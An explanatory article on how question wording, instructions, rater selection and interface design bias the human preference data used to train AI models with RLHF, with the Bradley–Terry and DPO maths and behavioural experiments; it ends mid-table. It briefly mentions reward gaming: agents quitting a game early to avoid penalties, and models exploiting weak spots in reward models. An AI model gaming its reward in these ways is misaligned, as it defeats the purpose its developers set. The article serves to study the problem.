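# How question design biases human preference data for AI training, and how to collect better data

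## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. In the most common form, a person called a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A developer collects thousands of these choices, fits a statistical model to them, and uses that model to train a chatbot to give the kind of response that people picked. This is useful because nobody knows how to write a formula for a tactful or helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better.

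A choice between two responses is a measurement made with a *comparison query*, which someone has to design. The query consists of a prompt, two responses, a question about them, a screen layout and a set of permitted answers. Changing any of these may lead the same person to choose differently, in which case the developer trains a different chatbot.

### Origins and present use

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns by trial and error to score highly. Good formulas are hard to write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that satisfied the formula by quitting a game early to avoid negative points, which defeated its purpose. The survey traces the idea of inferring the reward from people's preferences between behaviours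 to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. People giving this kind of feedback need to be able to judge how well a task is done, which is usually easier than doing it.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using human choices between clips of gameplay. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT established the training procedure that ChatGPT then made famous. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this procedure used about 10,000 worked examples to teach the question-and-answer format, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and a final round of reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

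Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. For mathematics and code, a program can often check whether an answer is right, so no preference judgment is needed. For much of the rest, developers use AI feedback, in which a second language model picks the better response or grades a response against a checklist for that prompt. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI judgment at less than a cent. Most popular open datasets for preference training are therefore synthetic.

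People are still involved, though. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one 2026 model, that it engages workers for "preference selection" among other tasks. OpenAI lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data of GPT-5.6, a description too broad to show how much of it consists of comparisons. Some research finds that the best mixture sends the hard cases to humans and the bulk to AI judges, and according to Lambert, companies often regard their human data as a major technical advantage. That may be why so little of it is public. Lambert observes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Most outside knowledge about question design comes from academic datasets,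 and how far it applies to the large laboratories is partly guesswork.

### One query from start to finish

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, uses as an example two answers from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and recommends checking a recent source. The human feedback favours GPT-4's answer.

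In a commercial project, the developer decides most of the steps behind such a record. The prompt may come from a rater, a writer paid by the developer, or logs of real use. The candidate responses usually come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models write differently and the comparisons are most useful when they cover the text that this model will produce. Most raters work for data vendors and follow long written instructions that the vendor and developer agree on in advance. According to Lambert, a small contract costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and the developer can expect to discard a good part of the early batches while the two sides are still settling what they want.

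Many interfaces then let the rater answer on a graded scale, for example five points from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out a tie. Developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before training, which discards much of this detail.

The rater's choice on the South African question has several possible explanations. The rater may have known that Zuma left office in 2018, thought the longer answer looked more serious, or found the advice to check a source honest. One comparison is not enough to tell these apart, and neither are a thousand if the correct answers are nearly always the longer ones. The choice also shows only that the rater preferred one response to the other, and both may have been wrong.

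### From choices to scores

The next step turns bits into numbers. A *reward model* is usually a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single score. Write $s(x,a)$ for the score of response $a$ to prompt $x$. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,a)}}{e^{s(x,a)}+e^{s(x,b)}}=\sigma\big(s(x,a)-s(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

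The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$. It depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. Adding 100 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score has no meaning in isolation.

Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the observed choices likely. With $\Delta$ for the gap, and $c=1$ if the rater chose $a$ and $0$ if the rater chose $b$, the cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

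$$L=-\big[c\,\log\sigma(\Delta)+(1-c)\,\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\big]$$

Suppose the current gap is 1 in favour of $a$. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose $a$ and 1.31 if the rater chose $b$, and the scores move further in the second case. If 100 raters judge the same pair and 73 choose $a$, the average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.58 at a gap of 1 and 0.86 at a gap of 3. The minimum is almost exactly at 1, where the predicted share of raters choosing $a$ equals the observed share. The procedure therefore recovers the proportion of choices in the data, regardless of what produced that proportion.

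### From scores to behaviour

In the last stage the language model generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty limits how far the model may drift from its starting point, because the reward model is only a proxy and a model under strong optimisation will find its weak spots. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to response $a$, the ideal end point of this trade-off is

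$$\pi^*(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\,s(x,a)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how strongly small gaps can act. With $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A preference that 73% of raters expressed has become, for practical purposes, a rule.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It solves the equation above for the score, which gives $s(x,a)=\beta\log\big(\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives an objective in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so training can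 work directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, but it does not protect against badly collected data, because it fits the same choices under the same assumption.

### Three places where design enters

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write a preference dataset as the product of three distributions. With $c$ again for the choice:

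$$\Pr(x,a,b,c)=\Pr(x)\cdot\Pr(a,b\mid x)\cdot\Pr(c\mid x,a,b)$$

A prompt arrives, candidate responses follow given the prompt, and a label follows given both. Each design choice acts mainly on one factor.

| Factor | Design choices that act on it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Who writes them; which topics the instructions encourage; which prompts the developer filters out |
| Candidate responses, given the prompt | Which models generate them; how much randomness the sampling allows; which responses meet in a pair |
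| Labels, given both | The question and instructions; order and formatting on the screen; whether a tie is possible; who the raters are; how a graded answer becomes a bit |

The second factor limits what the data can measure. Movva and colleagues give the example of secular and traditional values. If the two responses in every pair share the same outlook, no number of labels will show which outlook people prefer. The second factor also affects the learned scores when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails.

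The third factor leaves out the most, since the formula has no symbol for the question or the layout, though both influence the choice. A fuller version would be $\Pr(c\mid x,a,b,q,d,h)$, where $q$ is the question, $d$ is the display and the permitted answers, and $h$ is the rater. In most datasets $q$ and $d$ are constant, so nobody can tell from the data how much they affected the choices.

The factors are not always separate. In a long conversation, the dialogue usually continues from the chosen response, so one turn's label affects the next turn's prompt. When the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, they may be judging a response that flatters their own opinion. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question of whether the same person should do both. Using different people makes a live conversation hard to run.

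### Noise and systematic bias

Labels can contain both random error and systematic bias, and collecting more data reduces only the random error. For example, if 48% of a population would choose A over B under a neutral presentation, B is the narrow favourite. A layout that adds five percentage points to A's share raises its expected share to 53%.

With 100 labels, the 95% margin of error around 53% is about ten points, giving a range of 43% to 63%. That range includes the true value, and a careful analyst would not name a winner. With 10,000 labels, random error is small and the range narrows to between 52% and 54%. The true value now lies well outside the range, and the analyst confidently reports the wrong winner. In Bradley–Terry scores, the gap has moved from −0.08 to +0.12. Under the end-point formula with $\beta=0.1$, and a starting model that assigns both responses equal probability,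 this small shift changes the trained model from favouring B by 2.2 to 1 to favouring A by 3.3 to 1.

Careless clicking has a different effect. If every rater hits the wrong button 10% of the time, whichever response they prefer, a 48% share becomes 48.4%. Random slips pull every share towards one half but leave B ahead, and collecting more labels will not remove this distortion either.

Human preference data has systematic biases. Lambert's chapter on data collection lists raters' preferences for long answers, certain formatting, agreement with their stated beliefs and strong openings, and notes that the effect of subtle interface changes has had little study. Human data may still be less biased than AI feedback, since AI judges tend to favour their own output and one model's quirks repeat across every label it gives. Lambert's rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and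 AI feedback the reverse is therefore plausible as a comparison, but it understates the bias in human data.

### Whose preferences the data recovers

The goal is to infer what people prefer, and in what proportions, from their choices. The result is called a *recovered preference distribution*. For one person, it is the probability that she would pick A over B for each prompt and pair. This assumes that she has such a probability and that it is stable, which is doubtful for raters who answer the same query differently on another day. For a population, the distribution should also include how preferences vary from person to person, but the usual method loses information about this variation.

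The 73 to 27 split on the earlier pair could come from two different populations. In one, everyone leans mildly towards A and picks it 73% of the time. In the other, 73% of people always pick A and 27% always pick B. If each rater judges the pair once, both populations produce identical data, and a reward model with a single score per response learns a gap of 1 either way. Training then pushes the chatbot towards A, which does little harm in the first population but gives more than a quarter of users in the second the answer they consistently reject.

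There is evidence that some of what looks like noise comes from lasting differences between people. Movva and colleagues studied Community Alignment, a dataset of responses written to reflect diverse values, and used a few of each rater's choices to fit individual weights on subjective features. These weights improved their predictions of that rater's other choices. This analysis requires a record of which rater gave each answer.

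Differences between whole datasets are harder to interpret. Movva and colleagues found that a refusal lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points on LMArena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models. In HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers the win rate by 14 points. LMArena's visitors may care less about safety than Anthropic's raters did, but the two projects also used different prompts, models and instructions, and the labels alone are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed to the gap.

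## The wording of the question and the instructions

Different instructions may be one reason LMArena's visitors and Anthropic's raters seem to care about different things. To isolate the effect of instructions, a researcher has to show comparable groups the same items, ask each group a different question, and see whether their choices change. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Unlike with chatbot data, the researchers set the value of every event in the game, so they could check what each question led people to report.

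### Two ways to judge the same route

Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle moves across a grid. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. The game ends when the vehicle reaches its destination, which earns 50 points, or hits a sheep, which loses 50. After practising driving, participants compared pairs of short routes, most of them three moves long.

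One way to compare two routes is to add up the points that the vehicle earned on each. This sum is the *partial return*. With $\tau$ for a route and $r_t$ for the points earned at step $t$, the corresponding model of a rater's choice is

$$R(\tau)=\sum_t r_t,\qquad P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with total points as the score, and most research on learning from comparisons of behaviour assumes it.

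Another way is to judge the driving. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most points that a driver can expect to earn from position $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the most that remains available if the driver makes move $a$ first. The difference is what the move throws away, which is zero for a best move. *Regret* adds up these losses, and a rater who judges by it tends to prefer the route with less:

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2)-\text{regret}(\tau_1)\big)$$

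If every move has a predictable result, then $Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})$. Most terms in the sum cancel, leaving $V^*(s_0)-[R(\tau)+V^*(s_T)]$, where $s_T$ is the position at the end of the route. Regret is therefore the best total available at the start, minus both the reward collected along the route and the best total still available from its end.

The two standards can rank a pair of routes differently when one collects a coin and the other gets closer to the destination. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the destination, so the best possible total is $50-5=45$. On route A, it drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin on the last one. On route B, it drives three moves towards the destination and finds no coin.

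| | Points earned on the route | Best additional points still possible | Best total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A (coin) | −2 | 42 | 40 | 5 |
| Route B (towards the goal) | −3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |

A is better than B by one point on partial return, so the model predicts that 73% of raters will choose A if they judge by that measure. The predicted share falls below 1% if they judge by regret, because B is then better by five points. Two raters may therefore agree completely about what coins, moves and destinations are worth and still give opposite answers, because one judged by partial return and the other by regret.

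When outcomes depend on chance, a poor decision can lead to a good outcome, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. Regret measures how poor the decision was, while the *change in expected return*, $R(\tau)+V^*(s_T)-V^*(s_0)$, measures the outcome together with the prospects it leaves. Without chance, this quantity is regret with the sign reversed, so the two standards rank routes identically.

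### Showing, training and asking

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving raters towards one standard or the other: displaying the relevant statistic beside each route, training raters to calculate it, and changing the question. In each experiment they randomly assigned participants to a steered group or a control group. The table gives the percentage of choices in which the rater picked the route that the target standard ranks higher. The last column refers to a separate test of how likely the choices are under the probabilistic version of the same standard.

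| Method | Target standard | Raters, steered / control | Choices predicted, control → steered | Significant shift towards target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed statistic | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
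| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | No |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes, p < 0.05 |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | No |
| Question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | No |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | No |

The displayed statistics had a large effect, even though nobody told participants to use them. This is a proof of concept, because calculating them requires the reward function that a developer is trying to learn.

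A more practical approach is to train people to compute partial return or regret. Participants learned one of the two statistics, practised on sample pairs with feedback, and then labelled 50 new pairs. The trained groups also saw a rewritten question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the result reflects both training and wording. In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game and then labelled routes in a new spaceship game with different rewards. Only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect fatigue, because the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve the labels, because regret already predicted 73% of the control group's choices.

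The wording experiment changed only the question above the two routes. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The partial return question raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points. The regret question made no detectable difference, perhaps because the control group was already judging the driving.

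The researchers then added tunnels that send the vehicle to another tunnel at random, so that a good decision can end badly. To elicit change in expected return, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that raters would weigh both the points so far and the vehicle's final position. The question did not shift raters significantly towards that standard. It did shift them significantly towards regret, while the question designed to elicit regret, which asked about decision-making, did not. The researchers had chosen the wordings by ranked vote from candidates they wrote. If people who study these models cannot predict what a question will elicit, a developer has little reason to trust intuition about a new one.

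They also fitted a reward function to each set of choices and tested how well a vehicle trained on it could drive. In the game without chance, data from both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the control data did, though this comparison rests on reading the plotted curves, without a significance test. Choices that fit the assumed model closely can still produce a poor reward function if raters are shown the wrong pairs. People trained in partial return made choices that fitted the model much better than the control group's, yet the rewards learned from them often led to poor driving. The routes had come from random moves, and too few pairs showed one vehicle reaching the goal while the other was still on the road. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind improved the results.

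### From the game to chatbot data

Nine people per group is very few. Each labelled about 50 pairs, and the significance tests treat every label as independent, although labels from the same person tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is only 0.05, a standard survey formula shows that the roughly 430 labels in a group are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. The researchers also removed 33 of the 60 participants in the first wording experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks. Less careful readers might respond less to a change of wording, or respond differently. The unintended shift towards regret is one significant result among a fair number of tests and needs to be replicated.

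A more fundamental difference is that the researchers taught everyone in the game the same reward, so they could compare people's choices with a known answer. People who judge chatbots bring their own differing values, so researchers have no known answer for checking whether a new question has revealed a preference more clearly or replaced it with another.

Partial return and regret also coincide when the conversation ends after one response, as most chatbot training assumes, but they can differ in longer conversations. Suppose someone asks for help with a tax form without naming the country. One response guesses the country and gives full instructions, and the other asks which country it is. A rater thinking of immediate outcomes might choose the guess, while one thinking of good decisions might choose the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for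 language models in extended tasks like this, but they did not measure the size of the effect there.

### Whose standard the rater applies

Raters usually read instructions before they see the question, and those instructions determine whether they apply the developer's standard or their own. In a 2022 paper on labelling subjective text, Paul Röttger and colleagues call instructions to apply the developer's standard *prescriptive* and instructions to apply one's own *descriptive*. With prescriptive instructions, the developer writes a rubric for everyone to apply in the same way, so a disagreement between raters reveals a mistake or a gap in the rubric. Developers use descriptive instructions to find out what people think, and disagreement is part of what they want to learn.

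Disagreement between raters is hard to interpret when instructions mix a fixed standard with personal judgment, for example by defining harm and then inviting raters to use their best judgment. If raters split 73 to 27 on a pair, the 27% might have misread the definition, or they might hold a different view of harm. Averaging may be reasonable in the first case, but in the second it overrides a minority.

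*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) draws a finer distinction, between three reasons for a developer to defer to raters. The first is *extension*: raters may be standing in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. A fitting question is "Which best fits company policy?" The second is that raters' answers may be *evidence*, either about a fact ("Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?") or about a community ("Do you think that most people would find this offensive?"). The third is that a representative group may have *authority* to decide how the system should behave, in which case the developer can ask "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?"

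The question "Is this joke offensive?" leaves raters to decide which of their opinions to report, and those opinions can lead to different answers. Without contradicting herself, a rater could know that company policy forbids the joke, not be offended by it, believe that most people would be, and think a chatbot should be free to tell it anyway.

The choice also determines how to check the raters' work. Testing raters against the designers' own labels makes sense if the raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment. If they are meant to represent the public, the same test removes people for holding the views the developer set out to collect. High agreement between raters is a good sign when they apply a rubric or report a fact, but there is no reason to expect it when a varied population gives its own opinions.

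*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the approaches of two influential early projects. When OpenAI hired labellers for InstructGPT, one of its four selection criteria was agreement with its own researchers, which is close to extension. For its HH-RLHF dataset, Anthropic "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what counted as helpful and harmful, hoping that the diversity of a large dataset would make up for less checking. Someone who trains on both datasets is combining answers to different questions, even if the records look the same.

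### How much "helpful" and "harmless" leave open

Words such as "harmless" leave raters considerable freedom, which Buyl and colleagues call *discretion*, a term from law. In their example, a user feels tired and cannot concentrate. An accurate response might mention depression, diabetes or a brain tumour, another might send the user straight to a doctor, and a third might offer reassurance. All three aims are reasonable, and a rater's preference depends on how she ranks them. Judges face similar conflicts, but unlike raters, who only click on a response, they normally have to give reasons, and a higher court can review their decisions.

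To measure this freedom, Buyl and colleagues used 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The organisers of an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, had supplied these principles to start a public discussion of how a chatbot should behave. For each pair of responses in two safety datasets, the language model GPT-4o judged which response better followed each principle, or whether neither did. Each pair then falls into one of three groups. If the principles favour different responses, the rater has to weigh them. If no principle favours either response, the list offers no guidance. If at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, the principles determine the choice.

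Conflicts occurred in 15% to 20% of pairs. The results for the settled pairs, where no weighing should have been necessary, were more surprising. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, raters chose the response that the principles opposed 28.9% of the time, where random choice would give 50%. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, the figure was 14.4% for raters' general preference. Reward models that the researchers trained on the two datasets went against the principles in about 22% and 13% of settled pairs, so much of the pattern passes into the training signal.

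Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The raters never saw the 21 principles, and may have had sound reasons that the list omits. GPT-4o can also misjudge a pair. When tested as a rater, GPT-4o itself contradicted the principles less than 1% of the time, as expected, since it had supplied the judgments that defined them. On HH-RLHF, DeepSeek-V3 contradicted them 15.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9.3%. The 28.9% figure therefore probably reflects a mixture of carelessness, reasonable disagreement and GPT-4o's errors, in unknown proportions. It does rule out the idea that raters were all applying one obvious meaning of "harmless".

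PKU-SafeRLHF also allows a comparison between questions, because it records which response is more helpful and which is safer as well as a general preference. Buyl and colleagues used the conflicting pairs to rank the principles by their influence on each kind of judgment. The general-preference ranking ordered about 26% of principle pairs differently from the helpfulness ranking, and 32% differently from the safety ranking. The general question therefore measured some blend of helpfulness and safety, in proportions chosen by the raters.

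A longer rubric reduces this freedom only up to a point. Making a principle more specific may keep it from conflicting with others, but it will then apply to fewer pairs, and the rater must again use her own judgment on those it no longer covers. Adding principles covers more cases but also creates new conflicts.

### Knowing that the answers train an AI

Most instructions also mention that the answers will train an AI, and this information can affect the result. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested its effect with the ultimatum game, a standard economics experiment. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, here $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A person who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse low ones.

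Participants played 24 rounds as the second player and received offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from a person. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. The other 103 were not told about training. The first group rejected more offers of $3 or less (p = 0.01), and the groups did not differ on higher offers. Participants received only 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

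Participants may have been training the AI to make them more generous offers later, so a second experiment compared 127 people who expected to meet the AI themselves, 107 who expected that only others would, and 101 who heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more low offers than the control group (p < 0.001) and did not detectably differ from each other. According to TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the research, results were similar when participants learned that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

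The effect can also persist after people stop training the AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people who had trained an AI kept rejecting low offers in a later session, even after learning that their answers would no longer train anything. If this holds for paid raters, changing the instructions may not be enough to restore the ordinary preferences of someone who has labelled for months.

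Why people do this is less clear. The 2023 paper leans towards the explanation that they want to teach AI to be fair. But in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had participants train an AI to respond to offers that they or others would make later. Accepting low offers was the profitable choice, because it earned money immediately and trained the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected them anyway, which looks more like intuition than planning. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that people may have been "taking the easy way out". Some of the effect in the 2023 experiments may also come from a feeling of being watched, because the training groups saw a picture of a webcam on every round.

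For preference data, why people changed their answers matters less than the fact that they did. Almost every paid rater knows that their answers will be used to train an AI. If a developer wants to predict what users will enjoy in private, this knowledge systematically biases the data, probably towards whatever the rater considers respectable. If the developer wants to know how people think an AI should behave, a rater who keeps the training in mind may be giving the more relevant answer. Nobody has shown that the shift is as large for chatbot responses as for bargaining over cents in the ultimatum game, where an unusually clear norm of fairness guides people.

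### Should designers steer raters?

Researchers disagree about what a designer should do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue for steering how people answer. A learning algorithm has to assume some model of how people choose, and no model will match perfectly. Researchers usually respond by improving the model, but they could also help people answer in the way the model assumes. This is meant to change how people turn their values into choices, without changing the values themselves. Even with a perfect model of people's natural choices, a developer might prefer a different kind of label that an algorithm can learn from with less data.

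Instructions can produce a good fit without revealing what raters like. If a developer told raters always to choose the longer response, their choices would become almost perfectly predictable but worthless as evidence of their preferences. In the driving game, the researchers know the true rewards and can check whether the learned ones improve. A chatbot developer has no equivalent check. Participants also did not fully accept the rules they learned to apply. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), those trained to use partial return gave their rule an average of 4.2, compared with 6.3 for those trained to use regret. Their labels reflected the rule better than they reflected the participants' own views. That is a success if the aim is to prescribe how raters judge, but it contaminates data meant to describe what they prefer.

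Even a neutral question such as "Which do you prefer?" can steer raters toward one quantity, without anyone having chosen it. In the delivery game, the control groups' answers to that question matched regret much more closely than partial return. The result can be worse when raters understand the question in different ways. In the coin example, suppose that half of the raters judge by partial return and half by regret. About 37% will choose the coin, and the Bradley–Terry model will put it 0.54 points behind. That score describes neither group, because the coin is ahead by 1 point for one group and behind by 5 for the other.

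Steering raters is easiest to defend when it specifies what they should judge but leaves open which response wins. The questions "Which response is more accurate?" and "Which would you rather have received?" both do this, since people can still disagree about the answer. Telling raters that longer responses are more accurate decides the result in advance. The distinction is not always this clear, because a detailed rubric for harmlessness also decides many results. A developer may have good reasons to write such a rubric, but can no longer present the labels as a finding about what people prefer.

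One way to reduce the conflict is to ask more than one question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets under different standards, since knowing both that a lottery win is good and that buying the ticket was unwise is more informative than knowing either alone. Coyne similarly recommends splitting a judgment into dimensions and choosing for each whether raters should follow the designers, supply evidence or decide for themselves. PKU-SafeRLHF does this in a limited way by labeling helpfulness and safety separately. Asking several questions requires more labels for every pair. Because the final training step usually needs one score, someone also has to choose how much each answer counts, a choice that stays hidden when raters answer one general question.

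## When raters have no settled preference

Splitting a judgment into several questions only helps if raters have an answer to each one. Raters have to click either way, and a click based on a firm conviction looks the same in the data as one based on a passing impression or a guess. Behavioural scientists have studied this problem in surveys and laboratory choices since the 1960s, and researchers have recently begun to look for it in preference data.

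### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed their answers between interviews, in no particular direction. Converse found that the pattern fitted a simple model in which a minority held a fixed opinion and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin.

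An answer from someone who holds no view is a *non-attitude*. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper that applies this research to RLHF, explains that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A paid rater has another reason to answer, because the task doesn't continue until she clicks.

Other people care about the matter but have not worked out what they think of the particular case. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. One bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, and no single ranking of the two bets can explain both answers. Choosing seems to draw people's attention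 to the chance of winning, and naming a price to the size of the prize.

The wording of the options can have a similar effect. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group read that 400 people would die for certain under one programme, and that there was a one-third chance that nobody would die under the other. Only 22% chose the certain option, although the programmes were the same.

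In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed such findings and argued that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question draws their attention to. This *constructed preference* contains some information about a person's values, since someone who chooses the certain rescue does care about saving lives. But it may not predict what the same person would choose if the question were asked differently.

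Chatbot raters also give different answers in different formats. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 people back two years after they had contributed to the PRISM dataset. Each person talked to four models at once, then ranked the four conversations and scored each one on a slider. The model with the highest score was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with about 25% by chance. These mismatches are weaker evidence of constructed preferences than the reversals with bets, which ran in a predictable direction. A small slip of the slider could reverse the order of two models that seemed about equally good.

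The same people's general views appeared more stable. Kirk and colleagues showed each person the statement that person had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. A person may have lasting principles and still be unsure which of two answers fits those principles better.

### Stable answers to different questions

Some raters answer consistently but still cause a measurement problem because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which could mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

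In psychology, a test has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in the same way across the groups being compared. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) illustrates a lack of invariance with the statement "the child cries easily", from questionnaires on childhood depression. Agreement with the statement suggests depression much more strongly for a 19-year-old man than for a six-year-old girl. Researchers who used this item to follow children into adulthood could mistake a change in what it measures for a change in the children.

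Suppose a user whose father has just died asks a chatbot how to register the death. One response lists the documents needed, and the other begins with condolences and offers to go through the process together. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks the list, and one who takes it to mean supportive picks the condolences. Both may give the same answer again next month, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal that they interpret "helpful" differently. They might also agree about which response is more informative and which is more supportive. The raters in the driving game similarly shared a set of values but judged by different standards.

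If raters disagree about what a good answer is, a developer might train a chatbot that adapts to each user, but if they disagree about what "helpful" means, the developer should first fix the question. To learn which kind of disagreement it is, the developer can interview raters about how they understood the question, or look for items that people from different groups answer differently even though their other answers indicate similar views.

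*Annotator in the Loop* (2024) quotes a rater who wrote that the group spent "a lot of time debating on how we interpret the definitions", and that this influenced the ratings. Differences between groups of raters can have a large effect on a result. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes an AI system for scoring text whose scores agreed strongly with the ratings of one panel of people and were uncorrelated with those of another. Both panels were reliable, with coefficients of 0.79 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so reliability alone would not have revealed the difference between them. The result comes from one dataset and its cause is unknown. The panels may have differed in their values, their instructions or their reading of the task.

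### Searching for inconsistency in two datasets

To find out how common unstable answers are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. Most preference datasets contain few such cases, because each rater sees an item only once. They used two public datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people write their own prompts and score the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people read the same 150 requests and score, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each one.

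A small language model turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For two such lists $u$ and $v$, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and lower for texts with less in common:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

They counted a matched pair as inconsistent if the same rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within raters.

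| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
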